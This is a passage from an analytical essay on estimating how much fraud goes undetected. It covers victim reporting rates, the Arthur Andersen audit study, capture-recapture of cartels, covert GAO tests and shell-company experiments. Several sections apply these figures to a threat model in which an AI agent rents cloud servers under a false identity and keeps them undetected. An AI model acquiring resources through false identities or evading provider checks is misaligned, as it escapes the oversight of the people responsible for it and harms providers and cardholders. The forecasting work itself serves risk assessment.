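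Both explanations had some support. Men who earned more per crime had a lower risk of arrest, and the same man's risk was lower in months when he earned more per crime. But in the simplest model, each additional month of activity raised the risk of arrest by 4.3%, which would compound to an increase of about two-thirds over a year. The duration of activity still strongly predicted arrest after Ouellet and Bouchard accounted for competence. The number of crimes in a month mattered less once they accounted for the type of crime.

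These men also got away with most of their crimes. They typically committed about 30 a month and were active for about 14 months of the period, or more than 400 crimes each, and were arrested an average of 1.6 times. This seems inconsistent with the idea that prisons hold only incompetent criminals.

These numbers do not apply directly to fraud. On average, about 69% of the men's monthly crimes were market crimes such as drug dealing, where both sides want the deal and there is usually no victim to complain. Earnings per crime may also reflect a man's position more than his skill, since the organisers of a smuggling operation earn more than the couriers and run less risk. Ouellet and Bouchard acknowledge they cannot show that anyone avoided arrest through skill.

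The larger difficulty is that all 172 men were in prison. The study can show that competence delayed arrest among them, but not how many competent offenders were never imprisoned. Ouellet and Bouchard recognise that their sample probably makes the risk seem to grow faster than it does for offenders in general. They nevertheless write that even the most successful offenders are detected at some point. A sample of prisoners cannot establish this, because it excludes anyone who was never detected.

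## Estimating the fraud that was never recorded

To correct a recorded success rate, a forecaster needs d_S and d_F, the chances that a success and a failure enter the data. The records don't show how many successes and failures are missing, so researchers need other information, such as a survey, a fraudulent company's customer list, data from a period when investigators looked unusually hard, or a second list of offenders.

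Most of this research estimates d_S. Unrecorded failed attempts have attracted less interest, probably because governments want to know how much fraud costs, and a blocked attempt costs little.

### Complaints from known victims

The most direct way to estimate d_S is to ask victims whether they reported the fraud, as the household survey for England and Wales does. The FTC has sponsored similar surveys in the United States. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), a report to Congress, only 4.8% of the fraud victims in these surveys said they had complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies. Most of the victims had lost little. In the 2017 survey, the median loss was $100, and three-quarters of the people who gave a figure had lost $250 or less.

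Surveys miss people who never realised they had been defrauded. The economist Devesh Raval avoided this problem by taking the victims named in the evidence from nine FTC cases and checking whether they appeared in the complaint records. In cases where the average loss was below $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% where it was above $1,000. Each complaint therefore represented about 50 victims in the smaller frauds and about 15 in the larger ones.

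The nine cases were not a random sample of frauds. Many of the FTC's fraud cases start from consumer complaints or rely on them, according to its March 2026 testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy*. A fraud that nobody complained about had little chance of becoming one of the nine, so the reporting rate for consumer fraud in general may be even lower than Raval found.

The FTC uses Raval's rates to estimate how much money Americans lost in 2024. Its complaint database contained $154 million in losses of less than $1,000 each, and $12.6 billion in losses of $1,000 or more. The FTC divides each amount by the share it assumes people reported:

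$154 million ÷ 0.02 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

The first term is only $7.7 billion, so nearly all of the total comes from the second.

Raval measured the share of people who complained and grouped the cases by their average loss. The FTC treats the same percentages as shares of money and applies them to individual losses. If, among people who lost more than $1,000, those who lost the most were the most likely to complain, the database would contain more than 6.7% of the money lost, and the $196 billion estimate would be too high.

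### A few very large losses

None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. In 2024, 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost at least that much, and they accounted for 93% of the money reported lost. The FTC therefore has no direct evidence on how often people report the losses that contribute most to its total.

To show how much this matters, the FTC repeated the calculation on the assumption that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it.

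| Loss per person | Amount in the database | Estimate if victims reported 6.7% of the largest losses | Estimate if victims reported all of the largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | About $12.8 billion | About $196 billion | $31.3 billion |

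The two estimates are the same for losses below $10,000. The whole difference of about $165 billion comes from the percentage of the largest losses that victims reported, which cannot be calculated from Raval's cases. The total would be about $43 billion if victims reported half of those losses and about $79 billion if they reported a fifth.

The FTC calls its lower figure very conservative, and it is hard to believe that everyone who loses $10,000 files a report. The true total could also exceed the higher figure. Applying the survey rate of 4.8% to all losses gives about $266 billion. But in Raval's cases, people complained more often when more money was at stake. If that pattern continues above $10,000, the true total is below $196 billion, though we can't tell from the nine cases how far below. In its March 2026 testimony, the FTC told Congress only that the cost could be "as high as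 $195.9 billion."

A newer edition of the report, published in October 2026, estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) gives the bottom of the range as $13.5 billion. The range for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The top was about eight times the bottom in 2024 and nine times in 2025, so another year of complaints has not made the estimate more precise. The FTC still says that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood" (quoted in Novak, 2026).

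A few very large losses also dominate the figures for older people. In 2025, 6,769 of their reports described a loss above $100,000. These were 6% of their loss reports but 70% of the dollars they reported losing, according to Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*. The average was roughly $310,000 per report. Each of these reports adds that amount to the estimate if victims always report losses of this size, but about $4.6 million if only 6.7% of them do.

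The estimates for older people also depend on guessing ages, because only about 45% of fraud reports in 2024 included one. The FTC assumed that people who left out their age had the same mix of ages as others with similar losses, but it acknowledges some evidence against this. According to research by Raval and another economist, Grosz, when the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, the number of reports rose substantially, especially from older adults, and fewer people left out their age. A better web form can evidently raise d_S without any change in the amount of fraud.

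The Consumer Federation of America multiplies the losses that people report to the FBI by 7.1, which turns $20.9 billion into $148.2 billion for 2025. This assumes that victims report 14% of the money they lose. The FTC's two estimates for 2024 imply that they report 41% and 6.5%, respectively. Congress's audit office, the GAO, has recommended that federal agencies develop a single government-wide estimate of losses to scams, but the FBI disagreed and the FTC took no position.

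The number of successful frauds is easier to estimate than their total cost. Of every 100 people who reported a loss in 2024, 13 had lost $10,000 or more. Those 13 represent 13 victims if everyone reports a loss that large, and 194 if only 6.7% do. At Raval's rates, the other 87 represent between about 1,300 and 4,350 victims, depending on how many of them lost less than $1,000. The assumed reporting rate for large losses therefore changes the number of victims by at most 14%, although it changes the dollar total sixfold. Between about 2% and 8% of all victims would have reported.

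### Why survey totals can be too high

Correcting for unreported fraud always raises the total, but two Microsoft researchers, Florêncio and Herley (2016), think many published totals are already too high. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, they argue that estimates of cybercrime losses are based largely on a handful of people's answers, scaled up to a whole country.

In a survey of 1,000 people that represents a population of 200 million, each person stands for 200,000. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total. Surveyors can rarely check such a claim.

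The FTC nearly published an error of this kind. In its 2006 survey of identity theft, it discarded the answers of two of its roughly 5,000 respondents, one because the incident was not identity theft and the other because the answer was inconsistent with the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. In 1983, one wrongly recorded answer in a US Federal Reserve survey of household wealth added $1 trillion, or 10%, to the national total.

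Exaggerations and understatements don't cancel out in a large survey, because a loss can't be less than zero. A victim who forgets a $100 loss lowers the sum by $100. If an interviewer records the same loss as $100,000, the sum rises by $99,900, and it would take 999 forgetful victims to offset that one mistake.

Honest answers can also mislead when a few people have most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley use American wealth as an example. The richest 1% of households hold about a third of it, so a survey of 1,000 households would estimate that third from about ten answers. The richest 0.01% hold about 11%, and only about one such survey in ten would include any of them. Most surveys would therefore understate total wealth, and the occasional survey that included one of these households would greatly overstate it. Fraud losses can be at least as concentrated. Even without the two discarded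 answers, the average loss in the 2006 survey was $1,876, compared with a median of $500.

Counting victims instead of dollars keeps extreme loss amounts from distorting the estimate, since a person who claims to have lost $50,000 counts only once. But it doesn't correct for people who wrongly say they were victims. If 1% of the population are victims and 1% of everyone else mistakenly claim to be, the survey will find almost twice as many victims as there are. Victims may also be more willing to take part. If half of them agree to an interview but only a tenth of other people do, a true rate of 1% will appear as nearly 5%.

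The FTC's estimate from complaints is much less sensitive to a single false answer. At a reporting rate of 6.7%, an invented loss of $1 million adds about $15 million to the total, which is less than 0.01% of $196 billion. Widespread exaggeration would still be a problem, because dividing by 0.067 multiplies every overstated dollar by about 15. Florêncio and Herley's criticism applies most strongly to dollar totals from small surveys and much less to Raval's reporting rates, which come from matching names and do not depend on the losses people claim.

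### The fall of Arthur Andersen

Complaints are less useful for corporate fraud, because shareholders may not know that a company has misstated its accounts. Three economists used an accounting scandal to estimate how much of this fraud goes undetected. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not survive. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. Its clients all needed new auditors, who had good reason to check the books carefully. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices also looked for similar fraud at these companies.

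The economists compared how often fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when the extra scrutiny started, so it could not have deterred anyone from committing them. For either group,

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × chance of detection

If the two groups committed fraud equally often, dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown amount of fraud:

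share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among Andersen's clients = ordinary chance of detection ÷ chance of detection under heavy scrutiny

Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators catch 2 in every 100 ordinary companies and 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients, a ratio of one third. If heavy scrutiny exposes every fraud, then 6% of companies in both groups are committing fraud and ordinary scrutiny detects a third of them. If heavy scrutiny exposes only 80% of frauds, then 7.5% of companies are committing fraud and ordinary scrutiny detects 27% of them. The ratio is therefore an upper limit on the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny detects, because heavy scrutiny can't expose more than 100% of frauds.

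The economists' best estimate of the ratio was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The estimate varied with the definition of fraud. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed and 0.52 for cases in which the US securities regulator took action over a company's accounts. They used the 0.33 figure to calculate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. This is a lower limit, because a smaller chance of detection would mean more hidden fraud.

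These limits hold only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. In the invented example, if they had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the upper limit on detection would be 50% instead of 33%. Andersen's reputation makes this a concern, so the economists checked it with eight measures covering 1998 to 2000. Four counted frauds and accounting errors that later came to light. These can't settle whether Andersen's clients committed more fraud, because a lenient auditor might have had more fraudulent clients without more of them being caught. The other four used a company's published accounts to score how likely it was to be manipulating them, whether or not anyone caught it. Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of the eight.

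Suspicion may also have made lawyers and regulators more willing to accuse former Andersen clients over innocent mistakes. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive. If some of those accusations were wrong, the economists counted too many frauds in that group, and the real chance of detection could be above their limit.

Even as an upper limit, one third is far above the 2% to 8% of consumer victims who seem to report their losses. The two figures measure different things, but a large difference is unsurprising. Auditors, regulators and financial analysts examine a listed company's accounts, and lawyers can earn large fees by suing it, while hardly anyone has a comparable reason to investigate a $100 purchase.

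### Offenders caught more than once

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later counting how many animals in a second catch have marks. Criminologists and economists can apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of offenders.

Suppose a bank has a list of 100 fraudsters and the police have a separate list of 80, with 16 names on both. The bank's list contains 16 of the 80 people the police know about, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of the fraudsters the police don't know about, there must be 500 in all. In general, if the lists have n1 and n2 names and share m of them, the estimated total is

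N = n1 × n2 ÷ m = 100 × 80 ÷ 16 = 500

The two lists contain 164 different people, so the estimate implies that another 336 fraudsters are on neither.

The estimate depends heavily on the overlap between the lists, which is often small. If chance had put 12 names on both lists instead of 16, the estimate would be 667, and with 20 shared names it would be 400. The lists also have to be independent. If the bank passes many of its cases to the police, far more names will appear on both lists, and with 40 shared names the estimate falls to 200. Missed matches raise the estimate. If half of the 16 shared fraudsters gave the bank and the police different names, an analyst would find only eight matches and estimate a total of 1,000. This is a particular problem for identity fraud, because the fraudsters deliberately use different names.

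People who can never be caught make the estimate N too low. Suppose that, in addition to the 500 fraudsters in the example, another 300 work from countries where neither the bank nor the police can identify anyone. They appear on neither list, so n1, n2 and m stay the same. The estimate is still 500, although the true number is 800. Longer lists would not help, because none of the 300 would be on them.

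The same thing happens to a lesser degree when some people are merely harder to catch. Suppose there are 200 conspicuous fraudsters, each with a 50% chance of being on each list, and 800 careful ones, each with a 5% chance. Each list will contain about 140 names. About 52 names will be on both, and only about two of those will be careful fraudsters. The formula gives N = 140 × 140 ÷ 52, or about 377, although the true number is 1,000.

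In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) applied a more elaborate version of the method to cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete, for example by fixing prices. The data covered 492 firms in 110 cases that the European Commission uncovered between 1984 and 2005. Ormosi treated each year as a new attempt to catch the same population, which was possible because 94 of the firms were repeat offenders.

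A firm that the Commission caught in the first and third years, but not the second, must still have been catchable in the second. That year counts as a miss, and the balance of catches and misses shows how likely a catch is. Ormosi's model has two main quantities. The first, *p*, is the chance that the Commission catches a catchable firm in a given year. The second, φ, is the chance that a firm remains catchable from one year to the next. If both are constant, a firm caught in the first year has this chance of being missed in the second, caught in the third and missed in the fourth:

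φ(1 − *p*) × φ*p* × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − *p*)]

The first two parts cover the second and third years. The brackets cover the fourth year, when the Commission did not catch the firm, either because it was no longer catchable or because it was catchable but escaped. Ormosi wrote a similar expression for every firm's record and used a computer to find the values of *p* and φ that made the full set of records most likely. The best-fitting version let *p* change from year to year and gave φ a separate value for the year after a catch.

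The estimated chance of detection was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. It peaked in 1993 and 1998. The average was close to an earlier estimate of about 13% a year, which other economists had inferred from how long detected cartels lasted.

Ormosi's abstract describes the result as evidence "that less than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered." But *p* is a yearly chance of detection, so the total chance of being caught grows the longer a cartel lasts. At 15% a year, a cartel that lasts five years has a 56% chance of being caught. A forecaster who used 15% as the share of cartels that are ever caught would greatly overestimate how many escape.

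Firms that the Commission never caught are missing from the data, like the 300 unreachable fraudsters in the example. Ormosi reasons that their chance of detection can't be higher than that of the firms it did catch, so he treats the estimates as upper limits for all cartels. The Commission also tends to catch the members of a cartel together. The 110 cases involved 685 offences, about six per case, so the 492 firms provide less evidence than 492 independent offenders would. Ormosi tested for this and widened the margins of error accordingly.

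A firm's chance of remaining catchable was 29% in the year after it was caught and 88% in other years. The drop could mean that punishment led most firms to stop colluding, or that they learned to hide it better or went out of business. The model can't distinguish between these explanations, because in every case the firm disappears from the records.

### Applying the rates to cloud accounts

None of these researchers studied accounts at a cloud provider, and their results differ too much for a forecaster to use any one of them with confidence. Suppose a provider has discovered 100 accounts that customers opened under false names. If it discovers 2% of such accounts, the rate at which victims report small consumer frauds, the total is about 5,000. At 6.7% the total is about 1,500, and at the one-third rate for corporate fraud it is 300.

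The true detection rate may be low, because the FTC's figures depend on reports from people who lost money, and an AI agent that paid its bills might leave nobody with a loss to report. But a provider can search its records of every account and payment without waiting for a complaint, and if the agent paid with a stolen card, the cardholder might also notice. The rate could easily differ between two providers, or change at one provider when it buys new software.

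Providers could try the other two methods themselves. A provider could suddenly recheck a randomly chosen group of customers and compare the share of false identities it found there with the share it found among the rest, much as the economists did with Andersen's clients. Random selection would remove the worry that the two groups differed to begin with. Two providers could also compare lists of customers they had removed, but an agent that used a different name with each would look like two customers, so the providers would find too few matches and overestimate the number of impostors.

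Either method would give the provider only d_S, because new auditors and cartel investigators uncover frauds that somebody carried out and learn little about failed attempts. Measuring d_F as well requires knowing about every attempt from the start, as investigators do in a covert test.

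## Measuring success when every attempt is known

In a covert test, authorised investigators submit false applications and record what happens to each one. They know about every failure because they made the attempts themselves, and about every success because they hold the accounts. Both recording probabilities, d_S and d_F, are therefore 100%, and the success rate needs no correction for missing cases. Unlike surveys and matched lists of offenders, a covert test doesn't depend on a victim noticing the fraud or anyone catching the fraudster. Random audits, in which officials examine randomly chosen cases, partly solve the same problem.

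### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

Many Americans who don't get health insurance from an employer buy it through a government marketplace, and the federal government pays some or all of the premium for those who qualify. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal marketplace, estimated that it paid nearly $124 billion in these subsidies for 2024.

The GAO created 20 fictitious people to test the health insurance marketplace's controls, and *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) reported the preliminary results to Congress. In October 2024, investigators applied for coverage for four of them. The marketplace approved all four, and the government paid insurers about $2,350 a month for them in November and December.

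The investigators then applied for 2025 coverage for all 20 people, including the first four. The marketplace approved 19, and the investigators dropped the other application when its insurance broker stopped responding. The marketplace later cancelled one enrolment over missing documents, which left 18 people covered in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. The GAO created only 20 identities in total, although Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) described these 20 as additional to the first four.

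If real fraudsters had made these applications, the marketplace might not have recorded a single fraud.

| Outcome for 2025 | Applicants | How a real case would probably have looked to the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and still covered in September | 18 | An ordinary customer |
| Approved, then cancelled | 1 | A customer who didn't send the right documents |
| Dropped before approval | 1 | An unfinished application, or nothing at all |

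The tests measured whether applicants kept coverage as well as whether they got it. Of the 20 applicants, 19 got coverage, and 18 still had it in September. The 2024 tests are weaker evidence of whether applicants could keep coverage, because the coverage lasted only two months and ended before they had to produce any of the documents the marketplace requested.

If all 19 of the 2025 enrolments began in January, they ran for a combined 165 months or so, with one cancellation. The loss rate, which is the chance that a live account is closed in a given period, would then be about 0.6% a month. One cancellation is too few for a precise estimate, and any rate from almost zero to about 3% a month would fit the result. About 7% of accounts would be lost within a year at 0.6% a month, and about 31% at 3% a month.

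### How far the 90% figure can be trusted

Eighteen successes in 20 attempts is a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. If the true chance of success were 68%, investigators would get 18 or more successes in only about 1 in 40 sets of 20 attempts. If it were 99%, they would get 18 or fewer about as rarely.

This interval accounts only for chance. Its calculation assumes that the 20 applications were independent attempts drawn at random from a larger group, but the investigators designed the identities and chose how to apply. All 20 applications went to the same marketplace, so one weak check could have let them all in, and one improvement to the software might have stopped most of them. If the GAO had made 2,000 applications in the same way and 1,800 had succeeded, the interval would shrink to between 89% and 91%, but the forecaster would still know about only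 one marketplace.

The GAO calls the results illustrative and warns that they cannot be generalised to everyone enrolled. They do not show how many of the marketplace's customers are fictitious. As with card payments, impostors could succeed 90% of the time and still make up a tiny share of customers if nearly all applicants are genuine.

Similar results from repeated tests give better grounds for confidence than the interval does. The GAO ran comparable tests for coverage in 2014 through 2016, and Bagdoyan describes those results as generally consistent with the new ones, so the marketplace evidently had trouble stopping fictitious applicants for about a decade.

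That may have changed since. GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), published in July, still described the investigation as ongoing, so the figures for 2025 remain preliminary. By October 2026, the Trump administration had removed about 760,000 people from marketplace plans and then reinstated some, as Appleby (2026) reported in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some*. The administration released few details of how it chose them, so it is hard to tell whether applicants like the GAO's would have kept their coverage. But a monthly loss rate from a quiet period is a poor predictor of how long accounts will last if the organisation can cancel hundreds of thousands in one campaign.

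### Asking thousands of firms for an anonymous company

Private firms have different incentives from a government marketplace. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up shell companies, which are legal entities with no real business. Most shell companies are lawful, but criminals can hide behind one if nobody can trace its owner. International rules require that the authorities be able to find the owner, and in practice this depends on whether the firm that set up the company asked its customer for identification.

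The three political scientists wanted to avoid relying on known scandals, which they regard as unrepresentative because they have become public. In 2010 and 2011, they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each inquiry asked how much a company would cost, and most also asked what identity documents the firm needed. Two people classified every response separately, and a senior researcher settled any disagreements.

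The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds and lists 7,146 approaches in the first. The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because of small discrepancies in the published percentages.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
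| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without any identification | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, firms offered an untraceable company in about 9% of approaches but in 22% of the replies. If firms kept silent because the customer looked suspicious, 9% is the right measure of their controls. To check this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than nine in ten ignored that too. Most of the silence therefore had nothing to do with screening, and 22% is a better estimate of how often firms that answered their email would skip the identity check.

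The 9% figure is still useful for estimating how many firms a customer would have to contact to get an offer. At 8.7% per approach, the average is between 11 and 12. A customer who wrote to 10 firms chosen at random would have about a 60% chance of at least one offer, and one who wrote to 30 would have about a 93% chance. This is the same calculation as for pass@10, and is reasonable here as long as the firms don't warn each other about the customer.

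The researchers also varied the messages at random to measure how firms responded to signs of risk. Outside the main US sample, firms offered an untraceable company in 8.7% of approaches from a consultant in a low-risk country. The rate was almost the same, 8.9%, when the consultant's country and line of work were obvious signs of corruption, but it was 5.4% when they suggested terrorist financing. Fraud records could not have shown the effect of these signs, because they don't contain pairs of customers who differ only in how suspicious they look.

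The average also differs widely between groups of countries. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one such offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. A forecaster relying on reputation would have expected tax havens to be the easiest places to get one.

Between the two rounds, many governments tightened their rules on company ownership, yet the share of approaches that led to an untraceable offer rose from 8.7% to 10%. Findley and colleagues are cautious about this increase because they searched more thoroughly for firms the second time and some of the original firms had closed, so the two groups differed. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the controls had improved much.

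Both rounds measured only the first step, because the researchers never bought a company. Some firms might have asked for identification before completing the sale. A shell company is also of limited use for paying bills without a bank account, and banks are supposed to make their own checks.

The same three researchers later tested that step by forming 12 real shell companies and asking 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Banks were more likely to refuse or ignore companies with apparent links to terrorist financing. But Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that, overall, banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. This experiment also recorded how firms responded to an enquiry, so it can't show how long an account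 would have stayed open.

### Random audits and released payments

Random audits measure fraud that other people have committed, whereas investigators in a covert test create the false applications themselves. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the tax returns it audits because something about them looks wrong. Those audits recover money efficiently, but they can't show how much cheating there is among returns that look normal. To measure that, the IRS's National Research Program audits returns selected at random.

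If auditors examine one in every 10,000 returns of a certain type, each false return they find represents about 10,000 false returns. The IRS can examine some types more often than others and weight the results accordingly. Because the returns are selected at random, a confidence interval from the audit applies to the whole population, unlike the GAO's interval.

Auditors still miss things, such as cash income that left no paper trail. The IRS tries to correct for this by comparing its auditors. If some of them consistently find more undeclared income than their colleagues on similar returns, the difference indicates how much the colleagues miss. But the estimate still leaves out income that even the best auditor can't find, just as a capture-recapture estimate leaves out fraudsters nobody can catch.

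An audit of accepted cases also leaves out failed attempts. When a payment company's software blocks a payment, the company usually can't tell whether it stopped a thief or a genuine customer, so some companies let a small random share of flagged payments through and wait to see which ones the cardholders dispute.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's software flags 10,000 payments. The company releases 100 of them at random, and 60 turn out to be fraudulent. It can infer that about 6,000 of the 10,000 flagged payments were fraudulent. If cardholders also report 2,000 frauds that the software never flagged, thieves succeeded in about 2,000 of 8,000 attempts, or 25%. Without the released payments, the company might have assumed that all 10,000 flagged payments were fraudulent and calculated a success rate of 2,000 in 12,000, or 17%.

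The estimate is rough because the company released only 100 payments. The 95% interval for the number of frauds among the flagged payments runs from about 5,000 to 7,000, which puts the success rate between 22% and 29%. Unreported fraud could change the estimate more than this sampling error. If cardholders noticed only half of the unflagged frauds, there were 4,000 unflagged frauds in total, and thieves succeeded about 40% of the time. Releasing flagged payments helps the company estimate how many attempts the software stopped, but it still needs a random audit or a survey to find the successful frauds that nobody reported.

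Releasing flagged payments at random costs money, because the company knowingly allows some thefts. It may release only small payments, but then the results will not apply to large ones. If British banks released flagged payments at random and published the results, forecasters would have a better idea of how much of the £1.68 billion the banks reported stopping in 2025 was really fraud.

### From these tests to a cloud provider

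The GAO's success rate is probably higher than an AI agent would achieve against a cloud provider with strict checks. The marketplace has good reason to give applicants time to sort out discrepancies, because an eligible person it wrongly rejects may go without health insurance. A cloud provider that wrongly rejects a customer loses a sale. If it wrongly accepts one, it may have to absorb the unpaid bill, whereas in the GAO's tests the government paid the insurers. The four applicants in 2024 had fully subsidised plans, so they never had to make a payment that a bank might have queried, but an AI agent renting a server would have to pay every month.

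Small hosting companies may have more in common with the firms in *Global Shell Games*. Both sell an inexpensive service to strangers, often in other countries, and both could lose customers by requiring a lengthy identity check. A small host might still be stricter, because customers who send spam or attack other networks cause it trouble immediately, while a firm that sells a shell company may never hear about that company again.

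Investigators also behave differently from criminals. The GAO's staff tried to act as ordinary consumers would and submitted only 20 test applications. A criminal who submitted thousands would be easier to spot if the applications resembled each other. But an experienced criminal also learns from each rejection, which the investigators had little chance to do. These differences affect the success rate in opposite directions, and the tests don't show which matters more for an AI agent.

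No well-known study has covertly tested cloud or hosting providers. RepliBench came closest to testing the same steps, but it relied largely on simulated services. A covert test of real providers would need legal authority and safeguards for the companies involved. Investigators would apply to a random sample of providers, pay the bills on any accounts they obtained, and record every rejection and closure for at least several months.

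## What detected cases reveal about how long fraud lasts

An AI agent that rents a computer under a false name needs continuing access to it, so a forecaster has to know how long frauds last as well as how often they succeed. Nearly all published durations come from detected frauds, because investigators can't measure how long a fraud lasted if they don't know about it. Whether undetected frauds last about as long depends on how frauds end.

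### Two ways for a fraud to end

Suppose every fraud ends in one of two ways. Either somebody discovers it, at rate d, or it ends unnoticed, at rate e, perhaps because the fraudster has made enough money or lost interest. A value of 0.05 a month for d means that about 5% of the frauds running at the start of a month come to light during it. If both rates are the same for every fraud and never change,

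share discovered = d ÷ (d + e)

average duration = 1 ÷ (d + e)

If every discovered fraud enters the data, the share discovered equals the recording probability d_S. Discovered and undiscovered frauds last equally long on average, because both discovery and stopping cut frauds short, and discovery accounts for the same share of endings in every month. If d and e are both 0.05, discovery ends half of the frauds that end in the first month and half of those that end in the 30th, so the discovered frauds are a random half of the total.

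The average duration depends only on the sum of the two rates, so very different combinations can produce it.

| Discovery rate per month (d) | Rate of ending unnoticed (e) | Average duration | Share discovered | Average duration if the fraudster never stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 10 months | 90% | 11 months |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 months | 50% | 20 months |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 months | 10% | 100 months |

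An investigator who knew only the durations of detected frauds could not tell which row was correct, even with a million cases. The last column assumes that frauds end unnoticed only when the fraudster chooses to stop. An AI agent that needed its account indefinitely would have no reason to stop, so its fraud would last 1 ÷ d on average, which could be close to the recorded figure or ten times as long.

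### When frauds differ

Some real frauds are easier to detect than others. Suppose that half are easy to detect and half are hard, that investigators discover the easy ones at a rate of 0.5 a month and the hard ones at 0.02, and that both kinds end unnoticed at a rate of 0.05 a month.

| | Share discovered | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous frauds (d = 0.5) | 91% | 1.8 months |
| Inconspicuous frauds (d = 0.02) | 29% | 14.3 months |
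| All frauds | 60% | 8.1 months |

Conspicuous frauds are short, and they make up half of all frauds but about three-quarters of the discovered ones. As a result, discovered frauds last an average of 4.8 months, compared with about 8 months for all frauds and 12.9 months for undiscovered ones. A forecaster who relied on the discovered cases would underestimate the average duration of all frauds by 40%.

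The bias reverses if frauds differ in how soon they end unnoticed. Suppose d is 0.05 for every fraud, while e is 0.5 for half of them and 0.02 for the rest. The average duration of all frauds is still about 8 months, but discovered frauds now average 12.9 months and undiscovered ones 4.8. Most of the short frauds end before anyone notices them, while investigators have many more chances to discover the long ones.

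Discovered frauds can also last longer than average because the chance of discovery rises as a fraud gets older. Suppose a company starts reviewing customers' accounts only after a year, so d is zero for the first 12 months and 0.1 a month from then on, while e is 0.05 a month throughout. About 45% of frauds end unnoticed within the first year. The discovered ones last an average of 18.7 months, compared with 12.7 for all frauds. A company that checked new customers closely and then stopped checking would tend to find the short frauds instead.

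If frauds grow over time and auditors notice only large discrepancies, the frauds they find will mostly be older ones. *Fraud Power Laws* models such growth with a manager who manipulates a company's earnings without knowing how good the company's monitor is. Each time the monitor misses the fraud, the manager becomes more confident that the monitor is weak, and the fraud grows steeply. Stricter monitoring can increase fraud in this model, because the manager learns sooner when a monitor is ineffective.

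### Frauds that are still running

Data collected in December on frauds that began that year cannot include any that will last 18 months. Suppose frauds begin at a steady pace, end at constant rates, and last 10 months on average. By the end of December, only 42% of that year's frauds have ended, and those discovered by then lasted an average of 3.3 months.

Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park et al., 2024) describes its effect on estimates of the time between catching COVID-19 and developing symptoms. In early 2020, the data did not yet include people who would take longer to fall ill. Correcting for this raised the estimated average from 3.49 to 4.69 days, and the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 to 14 days.

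Choosing cases by the date of discovery removes the cut-off, because the data can then include a fraud that began ten years earlier. But it introduces another bias if the number of new frauds is changing. When fraud is growing, a large share of the frauds that could come to light today began recently, so the discovered cases are too short. With constant rates, their average duration becomes

1 ÷ (d + e + g)

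where g is the monthly growth rate of new frauds. If new frauds doubled every year, g would be about 0.058, and frauds that really lasted 10 months on average would appear to last 6.3. Early records of a fast-growing new type of fraud would therefore make it look more short-lived than it was.

### How long cartels last

Economists have studied these biases most thoroughly in cartels, whose customers often don't know they are paying too much. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, used the durations of convicted American cartels to estimate the chance that the authorities would indict a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. Their estimate was "at most between 0.13 and 0.17". Many later researchers dropped "at most" and treated 15% as a cartel's yearly chance of being caught.

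*What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...* (Harrington and Wei, 2017) showed why this was a mistake. In the paper's model, new cartels form at a constant rate. Each year, the authorities may discover a cartel, or it may collapse, for example because a member cheats on the others. The authorities may also discover a cartel that has just collapsed, since its members lose less by confessing once the profits have stopped. If every collapsed cartel were discovered, the discovered cartels would be the whole population and there would be no bias.

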